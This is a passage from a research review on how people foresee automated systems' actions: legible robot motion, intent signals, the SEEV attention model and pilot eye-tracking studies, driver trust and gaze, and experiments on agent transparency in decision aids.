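Each participant worked with a robot that moved in three ways: predictable, legible, and "functional", which merely reached the cup without hitting anything. The main test was the third order in each round, when the two remaining cups stood close together and the participant didn't know which one the robot would take.

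Participants identified the cup in 33 percent less time with legible movement than with predictable movement, and 17 of the 18 were faster. They were slowest with functional movement, but the researchers had deliberately used the least legible of several functional paths, so this result doesn't show how much a typical one would slow people down.

Legible movement did not significantly reduce the time to complete the whole order compared with predictable movement (p = 0.27). Some participants guessed the cup early but then looked back at the robot to check, losing part of the time they had gained. Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible movement overall.

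Unexpectedly, participants tended to rate the legible movement as more predictable than the predictable one, and some called it "direct" or "efficient", although it was neither. The researchers suspected that people who found a movement easy to work with decided afterwards that they had expected it. To check this, they asked 16 people online to imagine the reach and then watch videos without having to guess the goal. About 70 percent of the time, these people chose the predictable movement as the better match for what they had imagined. A questionnaire given after a shared task may therefore measure how easy the robot was to work with instead of how well people foresaw its movements.

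### Arrows, lights and headsets

A robot can also use added signals to show its plans, much as aircraft and cars show their planned paths on a screen. In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) asked 32 people whether a robot arm's planned movements would hit blocks on a table. People answered faster and more accurately with a headset that drew the planned movement over their view of the real arm than with a flat display or no display. Workers must also keep stopping to look at a flat display.

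*How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers that described 172 ways for robots to communicate their plans. Just over half showed a future movement. The others drew attention to the robot, showed its state, or asked a person to do something, such as open a door. Two-thirds of the 172 came from the robot itself or from equipment attached to it. Another 50 used something the person wore or held, mostly a headset, and only eight used displays or speakers in the surroundings.

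Hetherington and colleagues found that people understood an arrow projected onto the floor better than flashing lights, probably because the arrow points to an actual place, while people have to interpret the lights. Che and colleagues found that a vibrating wristband conveyed a mobile robot's plan to avoid a collision better than legible movement alone, and also reduced effort and increased trust. Aubert and colleagues studied a person and a robot taking objects from the same bins. Displays on the bins did not significantly reduce the number of physical conflicts, but combining a display with informative movement communicated the robot's target better than either did alone.

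There is less evidence about which technology suits which job. Researchers often use whatever robot and equipment they have, as Pascher and colleagues point out, so a result for one robot may not apply to another. A headset isn't always the best choice. *ReachVox* (2025), a paper on showing in virtual reality where a robot arm can reach, cites a study in which 20 people found a projected work zone more plausible than one shown in a headset.

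In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), Cohen, Bharath and colleagues compared several signals on the same four-legged robot. They showed 210 people online videos of it turning, passing a pedestrian, starting to move, or meeting someone at a crossing. After each video, participants predicted what the robot would do next by choosing one of six answers, including "other".

| Signal | Correct predictions |
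|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
| Speech | about 82% |
| Text | about 88% |

Without a signal, people predicted where the machine was going no better than random guessing, yet they rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7. When the machine signaled with body movement, they were right three times as often but slightly less confident, at about 4.2. Adding a second, matching signal did not make people more accurate than one clear signal did.

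The success of text isn't surprising, because a sign reading "TURNING LEFT" almost gives the answer. The researchers also enlarged the display in the videos, and they warn that video may exaggerate the benefit of explicit signals. Text is harder to read from behind the robot, and a visitor may not know the language. The researchers based the body movements on animation principles and earlier research and did not optimise them for legibility, so the 44 percent result is not a test of Dragan and colleagues' model.

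### Passing a robot in a hallway

When a person meets a robot in a hallway, its destination is usually obvious, because it is heading for the other end. The most efficient path to one end would be a very poor path to the other, so predictable movement is also legible. But the person still doesn't know whether to step left or right.

*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) compared different goals that a robot's movement could reveal. One version of the controller moved the robot to show its destination, while others moved it to show on which side it would pass. Participants walked back and forth to place stickers at each end of a hallway while a wheeled robot came the other way. In the first study, with 45 people, showing the passing side led to smoother walking, especially when the robot could update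 its choice of side. People also found the robot more competent and the task less demanding. The same formula for making movement legible can therefore produce more or less useful movements, depending on what the designer expects people to want to know.

The second study, also with 45 people, examined distraction. The model represents inattention by dividing every cost by a number λ, which is higher for people who pay less attention. In the two-cup example, raising λ from 1 to 5 cuts the probability of the intended cup from 0.80 to 0.57 for the direct reach, and from 0.92 to 0.62 for the exaggerated one. As λ grows without limit, every goal becomes equally likely, whatever the robot does. In the hallway, legible movement still helped distracted people walk smoothly, but their ratings of the robot did not consistently reflect this.

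### Where the model breaks down

The formula assigns probability only to the goals on its list. If the robot is reaching for a spoon, an observer who follows the formula must still divide all the probability between the two cups. With equal priors, the result also depends only on the difference between the extra costs. A wild swing with extra costs of 10 and 12.5 would give the intended cup the same 0.92 as the modest exaggeration, although a person watching might well think the robot was malfunctioning.

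This flaw also affects the search for legible paths, because with two goals the program can keep raising the score by making the path more extreme. Dragan and Srinivasa prevent this by limiting the path's total cost. They tested seven limits on the dot, with 297 usable responses. People identified the goal better as the limit rose to 40, but higher limits did not help further. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. Those shown the path with a limit of 320 were less confident than those shown the path with a limit of 40, and more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither object.

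Another possible remedy is to add "something else" to the list at a fixed extra cost, such as 4. The intended cup would still have a probability of 0.90 after the exaggerated reach, but less than 0.01 after the wild swing.

When several people watch a robot, a movement that is clear to one may be unclear to another. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out that earlier algorithms assumed an observer who could see everything, whereas real people watch from a particular place. A swing to the right is obvious to someone facing the robot, but someone at the side of the table sees the hand move mostly towards or away from her, which is harder to judge. Observers may also know different things. A colleague who told the robot which cup to fetch may prefer a direct reach, while a newcomer needs an exaggerated one. Pascher and colleagues found that nearly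 all the work they reviewed involved one robot and one person. They expect projections to suit groups better than headsets do.

The model also has to reflect what each observer considers efficient, because a path that one person finds predictable can surprise another. When HERB's supposedly predictable path did not match people's expectations, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought it would reach for the object. Two expected it to swing wide, one because its large hand might knock over the other object and one because it would be more careful than a human. A third thought it would move one joint at a time. Another expected it to grasp the object from above, and the last expected it to push against the other object for support.

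A robot could learn an observer's expectations from demonstrations, or people could get used to the way it moves. Early results suggest that familiarity helps, but much less when the robot's movements are unnatural.

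## How does expecting the next action guide where users look?

People look at part of a display because something there catches their eye or because they expect useful information there. A user who foresees a system's next action can look in the right place before it happens. Otherwise, she needs a signal strong enough to draw her attention, and pilots often miss signals meant to do this. Pilots also sometimes look straight at a correct label without realising what the aircraft is about to do.

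### Two reasons to look

Suppose the lane-changing car flashes an arrow on its dashboard before it pulls out. The driver may look down because the flashing catches her eye, or because the car is closing on a slow truck and she wants to know whether it will pass. In the second case, she may look before the arrow appears. If she expects an arrow and sees none, she can infer that the car probably hasn't found a gap, which she would miss if she looked only when something flashed.

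Researchers use eye trackers to study how expectations guide where users look. The eye takes in information during fixations, when it stays still for roughly 180 to 300 milliseconds, and takes in almost none during the quick jumps between them, according to *Application of Eye Tracking Technology in Aviation, Maritime, and Construction Industries* (Martinez-Marquez, Pingali and colleagues, 2021). Researchers usually draw a boundary around each part of a display and report the share of time people spent looking inside it.

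### The SEEV model

The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed the SEEV model, which explains where people look in terms of salience, effort, expectancy and value. Salience is how strongly an area's appearance alone attracts the eye. Effort is the work of looking there, which increases if the user has to turn her head or call up another page. Expectancy is how likely she thinks the area is to show new information, and value is how much that information matters for her task.

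The form of the model in Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, multiplies expectancy by value. Leaving out the weights that analysts can put on each factor, an area's score is

salience − effort + (expectancy × value).

Dividing each score by the total gives the share of attention that each area should receive. Suppose a pilot divides her attention between a mode line, a path display and a page of systems data, with these invented ratings:

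| Area | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode line | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 29% |
| Path display | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 57% |
| Systems page | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 14% |

The pilot then sees from her altimeter that the aircraft is about to reach the selected altitude, so a mode change must be near. Her expectancy for the mode line rises from 2 to 3, which adds 2 to its score. The shares of attention become 37.5 percent for the mode line, 50 percent for the path display and 12.5 percent for the systems page. The other two areas lose attention although their scores have not changed.

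A flashing box that raised the salience of the mode line from 1 to 3 would produce the same shares of looking time. A researcher who knows only those shares therefore can't tell whether the pilot expected the change or reacted to the flash. The timing of her glances is more informative, because only a pilot who expects the change has a reason to look just before it.

Other versions of the model add expectancy and value instead of multiplying them. The two forms differ most when a user expects nothing new. If the pilot's expectancy for the mode line falls to zero, multiplication gives the line a score of zero, so the model predicts that she will never look at it, however important it is. Addition gives it 2 out of a total of 11, or 18 percent of her attention. The multiplied form may underestimate how often trained pilots look at an instrument, since they can check it out of habit.

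Engineers can use attention models such as SEEV before they build anything. *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces* (Steelman, McCarley and Wickens, 2016) describes how these models can help designers choose between display layouts. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) describe NASA simulation software that uses SEEV to direct a simulated operator's attention.

Wickens and Sebok report that the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with how pilots divided their attention in an automated Boeing 747 cockpit. An extended model called N-SEEV, which also predicts whether people notice an event, had correlations above 0.95 with differences in how quickly and accurately pilots noticed mode labels appear. These correlations show that the model can rank areas and conditions well, but not that its percentages are right, because a model that predicted twice as much looking as took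 place could still have a perfect correlation.

Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) also compared N-SEEV with 25 studies in which pilots failed to notice unexpected events that affected safety. They were particularly interested in events that were not salient and happened outside central vision, where neither route to attention works well.

### How often things change, and what will change next

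Analysts often estimate expectancy from how frequently an area changes. This estimate is reasonable for planning a general scan, but it leaves out what a user knows about the current situation.

Björklund and colleagues recorded 418 mode changes during twelve simulated airline flights, according to Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Each flight lasted about an hour, so there were about 35 changes an hour. If they came at random, the chance of at least one in any ten-second period would be

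1 − exp(−35 × 10 / 3,600) ≈ 9 percent.

A pilot who knows only this rate has little reason to look at the mode line at any particular moment. But if altitude capture is armed and the aircraft is about to reach the selected altitude, she can be almost certain that the mode will change within ten seconds, and can time her glance to catch it.

Control room operators look more often at readings that fluctuate, change quickly or approach a limit, according to earlier work reviewed in *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2025). They may look at a fluctuating reading because they can't predict it, and at a steadily rising one because they can predict that it will soon set off an alarm. How often operators look at a reading therefore may not show researchers how well they can predict it.

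Telling people what to expect can change where they look. In a simulator study by van de Merwe and colleagues (also reviewed by Sarter), twelve Airbus A320 pilots took a break partway through a flight and learned that a malfunction would occur when they resumed. They had looked mostly at the main flight and navigation displays before the break, but afterwards they looked mostly at the display that monitors the aircraft's systems, and their scanning became more random. However, the researchers started a fuel leak straight after the break, so signs of the leak may also have drawn their attention there. The pilots also knew only that something would fail, which is less specific than knowing what the aircraft would do next.

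### Twenty pilots in a 747 simulator

The most informative study of this subject was published in 2007 by Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens. Before they had analysed the results, Mumaw (2000) described their question in *What's it doing now?*, a presentation about Boeing's research. They wanted to know whether pilots lose track of automation because they scan the displays poorly or because they don't know enough about the system to expect the right things.

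The participants were ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400. Each flew a simulated one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with an experimenter acting as the other pilot. They used real airline checklists and received instructions from a simulated air traffic controller. The researchers recorded the pilots' actions and eye movements and tested their knowledge of the automation after the flight.

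The scenario contained several events that required pilots to monitor or reconfigure the automation. For example, the controller took the aircraft off its programmed route, and the pilot had to return it to the flight computer's control. During the final approach, the display stopped showing the glide slope, the descent path to the runway. A pilot would find this hard to notice unless she expected to see the glide slope there.

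The researchers also put a false label on the mode line three times, once during the climb and twice during the descent. Each label showed a mode that would not normally appear in that situation. The aircraft continued to fly as before.

The pilots looked at the mode line only 2.5 percent of the time. An average glance at it lasted 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.60 seconds for other instruments on the same display, and was long enough for only one or two fixations. But the glances were fairly frequent. Over an hour, 2.5 percent comes to 90 seconds, or about 225 glances of average length, which is roughly one every 16 seconds on average.

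In each of the three events, 10 to 12 of the 20 pilots looked at the false label. Across all three events, only one pilot noticed that a label was wrong, early in the descent.

The false labels were an unusual test because the aircraft's software would not have produced them, so even a pilot who understood the aircraft well could not have predicted them. They also had no effect on the flight, so every other instrument looked normal. Pilots seldom noticed that a label was inappropriate, but they might still have noticed a real change that soon affected the aircraft's speed or height.

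Another event followed the aircraft's real rules. When the pilot entered a new cruise altitude, the automation switched from VNAV PTH, a mode that follows the programmed vertical path, to VNAV ALT, which holds the current altitude. In VNAV ALT, the aircraft does not descend at the planned point unless the pilot takes an extra step. A pilot who read the mode label and knew this rule could have predicted well in advance that the aircraft would stay level.

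Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that only four of 20 pilots made sure the aircraft was in the right mode before the descent point. Nine of the other 16 had looked at VNAV ALT on the display but did nothing to change it. Many of those whose aircraft stayed level were surprised and didn't understand why.

So more than half of the pilots who failed to secure the right mode had looked at the label that could have warned them. They may not have registered which mode it named, or may have read it correctly but not known what it meant for the descent. Eye movements alone can't show which. A smaller study, reviewed by Sarter, suggests that pilots sometimes don't register the name. Diez and colleagues interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots during simulated flights and asked what the displays showed. The pilots recalled altitude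 and airspeed well and could say whether a mode was active, but often not which one, particularly when it controlled the vertical path.

### Why users may not look for a change they don't foresee

Pilots in several studies preferred to watch what the aircraft was doing. Huettig and colleagues found that pilots flying a simulated Airbus A340 spent 4.7 percent of their looking time on mode labels, much less than on altitude or airspeed. Dill and Young found a higher figure in a NASA simulator, where at least one of the two pilots was looking at the mode labels for about 12 percent of the flight. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second counts both pilots.

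Altitude and airspeed are worth watching because they show whether the aircraft is flying safely now. But they may reveal a wrong mode only after it has affected the flight, as in Woods and Sarter's account of automation surprises.

A user who doesn't foresee a mode change has little reason to look for it. If she misses it, her idea of the system is out of date, which makes the next change harder to foresee. In the SEEV model, her expectancy stays low just when the mode line shows new information.

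This cycle of expecting and looking can also help users. The Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organisation, says in its guidance on using automation that effective monitoring lets pilots anticipate the whole sequence of mode labels through successive phases of flight. A pilot who expects a particular label next knows when to look, and what she sees then helps her anticipate the one after it.

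Björklund and colleagues' results fit this account but don't prove it. The pilots looked at the mode line within ten seconds of 47 percent of the mode changes, and between ten and twenty seconds after another 13 percent. They never visually checked the remaining 40 percent. Once a change has gone unnoticed for twenty seconds, the display may no longer show anything that would prompt pilots to look.

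In the same study, pilots had caused 247 of the 418 changes themselves, and the automation had made the other 171. There was no significant difference in how often pilots checked the two kinds, even though they knew their own changes were coming. This suggests that expecting a change doesn't always draw the eye. Perhaps some pilots looked because they expected a new label, while others were so sure of what they had selected that they didn't bother to check. The SEEV model allows for this, because a user who already knows what a label will show expects little new information from it.

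Training can give users a reason to look that doesn't depend on having seen the last change. The UK's aviation regulator, the CAA (2013), considers briefings important because it treats the system's expected behaviour and the predicted flight path as an essential part of monitoring. If two pilots agree before the descent that the mode line should read VNAV PTH, they can check the display against that label. Checking the mode line at fixed points would also work for changes that nobody foresaw, as long as the pilots know which label would be wrong.

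### How salient does a signal have to be?

McDermott and colleagues want a system's intentions to be salient as well as visible because a salient signal can draw a user's attention even when the user does not expect a change.

Making a change more noticeable may not be enough to get users to look at it. On the Boeing displays that the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) describes, a green box appears briefly around a new mode label, but Boeing's research indicated that pilots missed 30 to 40 percent of these changes. Showing the box for longer would help some pilots who look late, but many never look at all. A larger or brighter box might get more of them to look, and a sound could alert a pilot who was looking out of the window.

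The MITRE requirement sets no threshold for salience. A developer could make it testable by specifying, for instance, that 95 percent of users must notice a planned lane change within two seconds while they are watching the road. The right figure would depend on how serious a missed change could be.

McDermott and colleagues list separate requirements for directing attention to likely events and for doing so early enough for the operator to intervene effectively. A box that appears when the mode changes may be salient enough but come too late. A signal helps a user predict only if it draws attention to the armed mode or planned manoeuvre before it takes effect.

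A system that highlighted every intention could also distract its user. The car's driver might look down at a flashing arrow when she should be checking her mirror. McDermott and colleagues also want systems to emphasise information according to its importance, minimise false alarms, and judge when they can interrupt. These aims conflict with the demand for salience, and the guide leaves designers to balance them.

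Herdt and colleagues tried to make alarms less noticeable when users already expected them. They asked 24 engineering students to watch recorded readings from a simulated plant and click on any that they thought would set off an alarm within four seconds, while also keeping the water in a tank between 20 and 60 percent full. Three versions of the system treated an alarm as anticipated if the student had fixated on the reading at least twice between one and four seconds before the alarm. Depending on the version, the reading also had to be near its limit, fluctuating strongly, or on course to cross its limit. When both conditions were met, the system silenced the alarm and showed only a yellow outline.

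The odds that a student had correctly predicted the alarm were about 3.9 times as high when the software detected these signs. This supports the idea that people look where they expect something to happen. But the students had to click on a reading to record their prediction, and people normally look at what they click on, so the task may account for part of the link. Students preferred the adjusted alarms overall, but did not control the water tank significantly better with them (p = 0.26).

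The 747 study is a reason for caution about this approach. A simple eye-tracking system would have counted the pilots who looked at VNAV ALT without understanding it as aware of the mode. A system that suppressed warnings whenever users looked in the right place could therefore withhold them from people who still needed them. The experiment with students can't show whether professional operators would look and predict in the same way, because the students had little or no experience of industrial plants.

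### Where drivers look

Drivers of automated cars have to divide their attention between the road, the dashboard and whatever else they are doing. Like pilots, they may look less at one place because they have learned what to expect there.

Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) tested 59 Swedish drivers in a simulator for *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*. The car drove itself through snow, which reduced its ability to do so. Only one of the two groups saw a continuous display of the uncertainty in the car's ability to keep driving.

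On average, drivers with the display spent more time looking away from the road ahead, but they also took control faster when they needed to. This is plausibly because the display showed them when they might have to act, so they could look away while the car was performing well. The experiment did not establish that they could foresee any particular manoeuvre. Such a display might show a driver that the car is close to its limit, but not whether it will brake, drift or hand over control.

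The drivers with the display looked away more but reported trusting the car less. If looking away were simply a sign of trust, they would be expected to report more trust.

In *Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues (2016) asked 35 people to do a visually demanding task while a simulated car drove itself. They found the more familiar pattern, in which participants who reported more trust tended to check on the automation less often. Both results can be true because people who trust a car more may check it less than others using the same car, while a display that shows the car's limits can reduce trust and still give drivers a better idea of when they can safely look away.

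### Does looking less mean trusting more?

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, treat trust as an attitude that researchers can only infer. They warn that many measures capture only one part of it. They distinguish trust from trusting behaviour, in which a person takes a risk by relying on a machine. Looking away from the road is at most trusting behaviour, and it can have causes other than trust.

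An eye tracker could record three drivers each looking away for ten seconds, all for different reasons. One might know that the car will stay in its lane until it has passed the next exit, in which case she is predicting well and would learn little from constant checking. Another might look away because the car has always been reliable, although he has no idea what it will do at the exit. A third might distrust the car but have just received an alarming text message.

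A driver who has never had a problem may be complacent, meaning that he checks less than he should, given the car's reliability and the possible consequences. *Effects of the Automation Level on Gaze Behavior*, a flight simulator study, names complacency and over-confidence as possible causes of poor instrument monitoring. Researchers can't show complacency from total looking time alone, because they also need a standard for how much checking would have been enough.

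People may also look less at something because their job has changed. In 1978, Spady compared where seven airline pilots looked when flying approaches by hand and with the autopilot in a Boeing 737 simulator. Sarter reports that when flying by hand, they spent 73 percent of the time looking at the flight director, an instrument that shows how to steer. This fell to 52 percent when the autopilot was flying. They no longer needed the instrument to control the aircraft from moment to moment, so the drop doesn't necessarily reflect how much they trusted the autopilot.

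Gaze is also an imperfect record of attention. Mumaw and Billman point out that a pilot may be looking at a display while thinking about a holiday or listening to the radio. She may also notice a moving speed scale without looking directly at it. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, almost half of the people following the action in a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. Expectations can direct a viewer's eyes to the right place and still keep the viewer from noticing something unexpected there.

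For this reason, Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye tracking with other measures. Researchers can ask users what they think the system is doing, test their knowledge of its rules, and see whether they take the right action. For the driver who looks away, the most useful question is what the car will do next. If she answers correctly, and also knows what would make the car do something else, her looking away is much less worrying than if she had no idea. Researchers need to ask about her trust separately, because she might confidently predict that the car will brake too late.

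### Which studies varied what users could foresee?

Most of these experiments measured people's gaze carefully but did not vary how well they could foresee the system's next action.

| Study | What the researchers varied or compared | What it shows about prediction and gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens | The events in one flight, including false labels and a real mode change | Pilots can look at a label without foreseeing its effect |
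| Björklund and colleagues | Changes made by pilots and by the automation | Both kinds went unchecked about equally often |
| van de Merwe and colleagues | Whether pilots knew that a fault was coming | Gaze shifted, but the fault itself may have contributed |
| Herdt and colleagues | How readings behaved, and how the system adjusted its alarms | Correct predictions went with earlier fixations |
| Helldin and colleagues | Whether drivers saw the car's uncertainty | Drivers with the display looked at the road less and took over faster |
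| Hergeth and colleagues | Nothing about predictability; they compared trust with gaze | People who trusted the car more checked it less |

Helldin and colleagues came closest to varying predictability in a car, because they gave one group a display with information about the car's limits. Herdt and colleagues varied how the readings behaved, which probably made some alarms easier to foresee than others. But the readings also differed in appearance, which could have affected where people looked.

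A cleaner experiment would keep the car and its dashboard the same and vary only what drivers know. Half could learn the rule for passing slow trucks, while the other half spend the same time learning something irrelevant, such as how to adjust the seats. The researchers would then stop the simulation at unpredictable moments and ask what the car was about to do. If knowing the rule guides where drivers look, those who learned it should check the mirror and dashboard more often than the others just before a lane change, and less often when the road ahead is empty. Their total time looking at the dashboard might not differ.

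## Does showing a system's future actions improve human performance?

People usually make better decisions about a system's advice when its display shows more about the system's goals, reasons, and predicted outcomes. Researchers haven't established how much of this benefit comes from the forecasts, because most have added them to displays that already showed goals and reasons. The benefit is clearer when the system is right than when it is wrong.

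### How researchers measure foresight

The most direct way to measure foresight is to stop the task and ask. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), an experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the displays, and asks about each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Only questions about the third level, such as which lane a car will be in five seconds later, test foresight. The experimenter scores the answers against what the simulated car does next.

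Raw scores can be misleading. If a question has *k* possible answers, guessing gets 1/*k* of them right, and a common correction for a score *p* is

(*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

With four answer choices, a driver who gets 70 percent right scores 60 percent after correction for guessing. The correction doesn't help when one answer is usually right. If the car stays in its lane after eight pauses out of ten, a driver who always answers "same lane" gets 80 percent right without anticipating what the car will do.

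Researchers also measure response times, since a driver who expects to take over should reach for the wheel sooner. But a driver may also decide quickly because she accepted the car's advice without checking it.

Self-report is the easiest way to measure situation awareness, and probably the weakest. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate their own awareness. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describe an experiment in which more transparency improved SAGAT scores but not SART ratings. They suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than their awareness. The viewers of Cohen and colleagues' robot videos showed that confidence is a poor substitute for awareness.

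Many experiments on transparency measure how often people accept or reject a system's advice, not how well they predict its actions. Accepting correct advice is scored as a hit, and rejecting it as disuse. Accepting wrong advice is scored as misuse, and rejecting it as a correct rejection. These scores matter in practice, but a user can make a correct rejection by spotting a mistake in the system's arithmetic, without predicting what the system will do.

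### The three-level model

Much of this research uses a model from the US Army Research Laboratory, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. It sorts the information that a system can show into three levels:

- Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it took into account.
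- Level 3 covers its projections, including likely consequences, the chance of success, and the uncertainty in these forecasts.

A car could show the driver its planned action, the reasons for it, and the predicted result. For example, it might announce a lane change to the left, explain that the truck ahead is slow and the next lane is clear, and estimate that passing will save two minutes unless the gap closes.

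This model puts the car's next action in level 1, so every participant in an experiment that adds level 3 can already see it. Such an experiment usually tests whether people do better when they also see what the action is likely to lead to, not whether showing the next action helps.

The levels resemble Endsley's but don't have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that a user who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. They expect transparency to reduce trust when the system is unreliable. They also expect more information to mean more work for the user, unless the system takes over some of the calculations.

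### Choosing between two plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), participants gave orders to a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of each eight, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted.

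*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, describes an experiment that gave participants three levels of information about a system's recommendations. The lowest level showed only the basic plan. The middle level added reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage, and the highest added uncertainties, such as how fog might affect speed. Participants accepted correct recommendations 87 percent of the time when they saw reasons, 11 points more than with the basic plan. Adding uncertainties raised the figure to 89 percent, which was not a reliable improvement. Each participant received only five correct recommendations at each level, so two points amount to about one extra correct acceptance for every ten people.

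Neither workload nor response time increased with transparency. This was encouraging, because earlier research had found that transparency improved performance but also increased workload and slowed responses. The result provides little evidence about forecasts, though, because participants at the top transparency level were shown what the agent was unsure of, not what it expected to happen.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people a similar job in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. On each of 120 missions, participants had 60 seconds to choose between two unmanned vehicles by comparing their travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover them. The importance of each factor changed between missions, and hazards such as thunderstorms could alter a vehicle's figures. An automated aid recommended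 one vehicle.

All participants saw the aid's final scores and which vehicle it rated better on each factor. Half also saw how it had calculated those scores, with a symbol for each hazard it had counted and the number it had added or subtracted. The aid was fully accurate on 90 percent of missions for some participants and 65 percent for others. Its errors were either missing a hazard or miscalculating a hazard's effect.

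| Measure | Final scores only | Scores and how the aid reached them |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 88% | 94% |
| Time to reach a correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Workload, out of 100 | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 60.3 | 64.8 |

The extra detail explained about 13 percent of the variance in hits and 15 percent in decision time, after setting aside the effect of reliability, but only 2 percent in workload. It helped most when the aid was unreliable. Among people who saw only the final scores, the hit rate was about one standard deviation lower with the 65 percent aid than with the 90 percent one (*d* = 1.06). Among those who saw the extra detail, the difference was not significant.

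Seeing the detail did not make people better at rejecting wrong recommendations. With the 90 percent reliable aid, people rejected 65 percent of them when they saw the detail and 67 percent when they didn't. People who saw the detail rejected 76 percent with the less reliable aid, so they apparently checked less when the aid was usually right. These figures rest on few cases, because the 90 percent reliable aid made errors on only 12 missions, and on some of those it still recommended the right vehicle.

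Gegoff and colleagues describe the extra detail as roughly equivalent to adding level 3, since it included the projected impact of each hazard. But it also let participants check the aid for errors. If a thunderstorm appeared on the map but had no symbol on the graph, they could see that the aid had missed it. Such checks also helped participants score hits, because a hit required both choosing the right vehicle and correctly saying whether the aid's information was accurate. The improvement may therefore have come more from making errors easier to find than from foresight.

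### Nuclear control rooms

Van de Merwe and colleagues summarise three experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson ran with licensed nuclear operators. In the first two, the automation controlled individual components. The more transparent version showed the automation's current activity beside each component on the main displays, and gave operators more detailed displays and spoken messages. With this version, operators reported less workload, responded faster to disturbances, noticed more deviations in the plant, and achieved more of their goals. They rated their own situation awareness higher only in the second experiment, when the spoken messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

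The third experiment introduced an agent that started up the whole plant from cold. Separate displays showed the part of the sequence it was carrying out, any alerts, its past and current activities, and a list of actions to be taken. Operators with these displays did no better on situation awareness, workload or goals than operators who had to work out the agent's progress from plant readings. They also detected fewer deviations and did less to verify information.

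This result is evidence that a list of future steps doesn't always help. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators may not have been able to watch the agent and the plant at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. However, the third experiment differed from the first two in both the kind of automation and the position of the information, so it's hard to say which difference mattered. The list was also only one of several additions.

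### A navigation aid with a confidence figure

In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), psychology students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions. An aid recommended turning left, turning right, or staying on course. It based each recommendation on the distance between the ships, the length of the detour, and the rules of navigation, which favour turning right to pass behind the other ship.

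The first experiment had 72 participants and tested an explanation given in advance. An earlier version of the aid had ignored the navigation rules, and people had often rejected its advice to turn left. The new version took the rules into account, and the instructions explained this. Participants followed correct advice to turn left 61 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent in the earlier study. They followed wrong advice 68 percent of the time, down from 85 percent. Both changes are promising, but the algorithm and the explanation changed together, and the two studies used different groups of students.

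In the second experiment, 56 participants used the aid, and some of them also saw a figure for its confidence in each recommendation. Those who saw the figure followed the aid on 75.3 percent of trials, and the others did so on 72.2 percent. In a Bayesian test, the data were about three times as likely if the figure made no difference as if it did (a Bayes factor of 0.32). The figure also didn't significantly affect how safely people steered.

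The confidence figures were not very informative, which may be part of the explanation.

| Difficulty of the problem | Displayed confidence | Turn advice that was correct | Advice followed, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% | 73.4% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% | 64.3% |

The aid's accuracy varied by 41 percentage points between easy and hard problems, but its displayed confidence varied by only 15. A participant who saw a confidence of 78 percent could not have known that the aid was never wrong on problems of that kind. So the experiment casts doubt on these particular confidence values more than on displaying confidence in general.

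### Reviews and newer trials

Van de Merwe and colleagues started with 1,714 search results and ended up with 17 experiments in safety-critical fields. The benefits depended on the person's job:

- Where people responded to proposals, transparency generally helped them accept good ones and reject bad ones, without adding to their workload. The effect on speed was inconsistent.
- Where people supervised automation and could step in, the results also leaned towards better performance. The third control-room experiment was an exception.
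- Where people only watched, there was no clear pattern, partly because the researchers rarely gave them anything to do that could be scored.

Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other people without relevant expertise, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Some papers reported so few statistics that the reviewers couldn't calculate an average effect.

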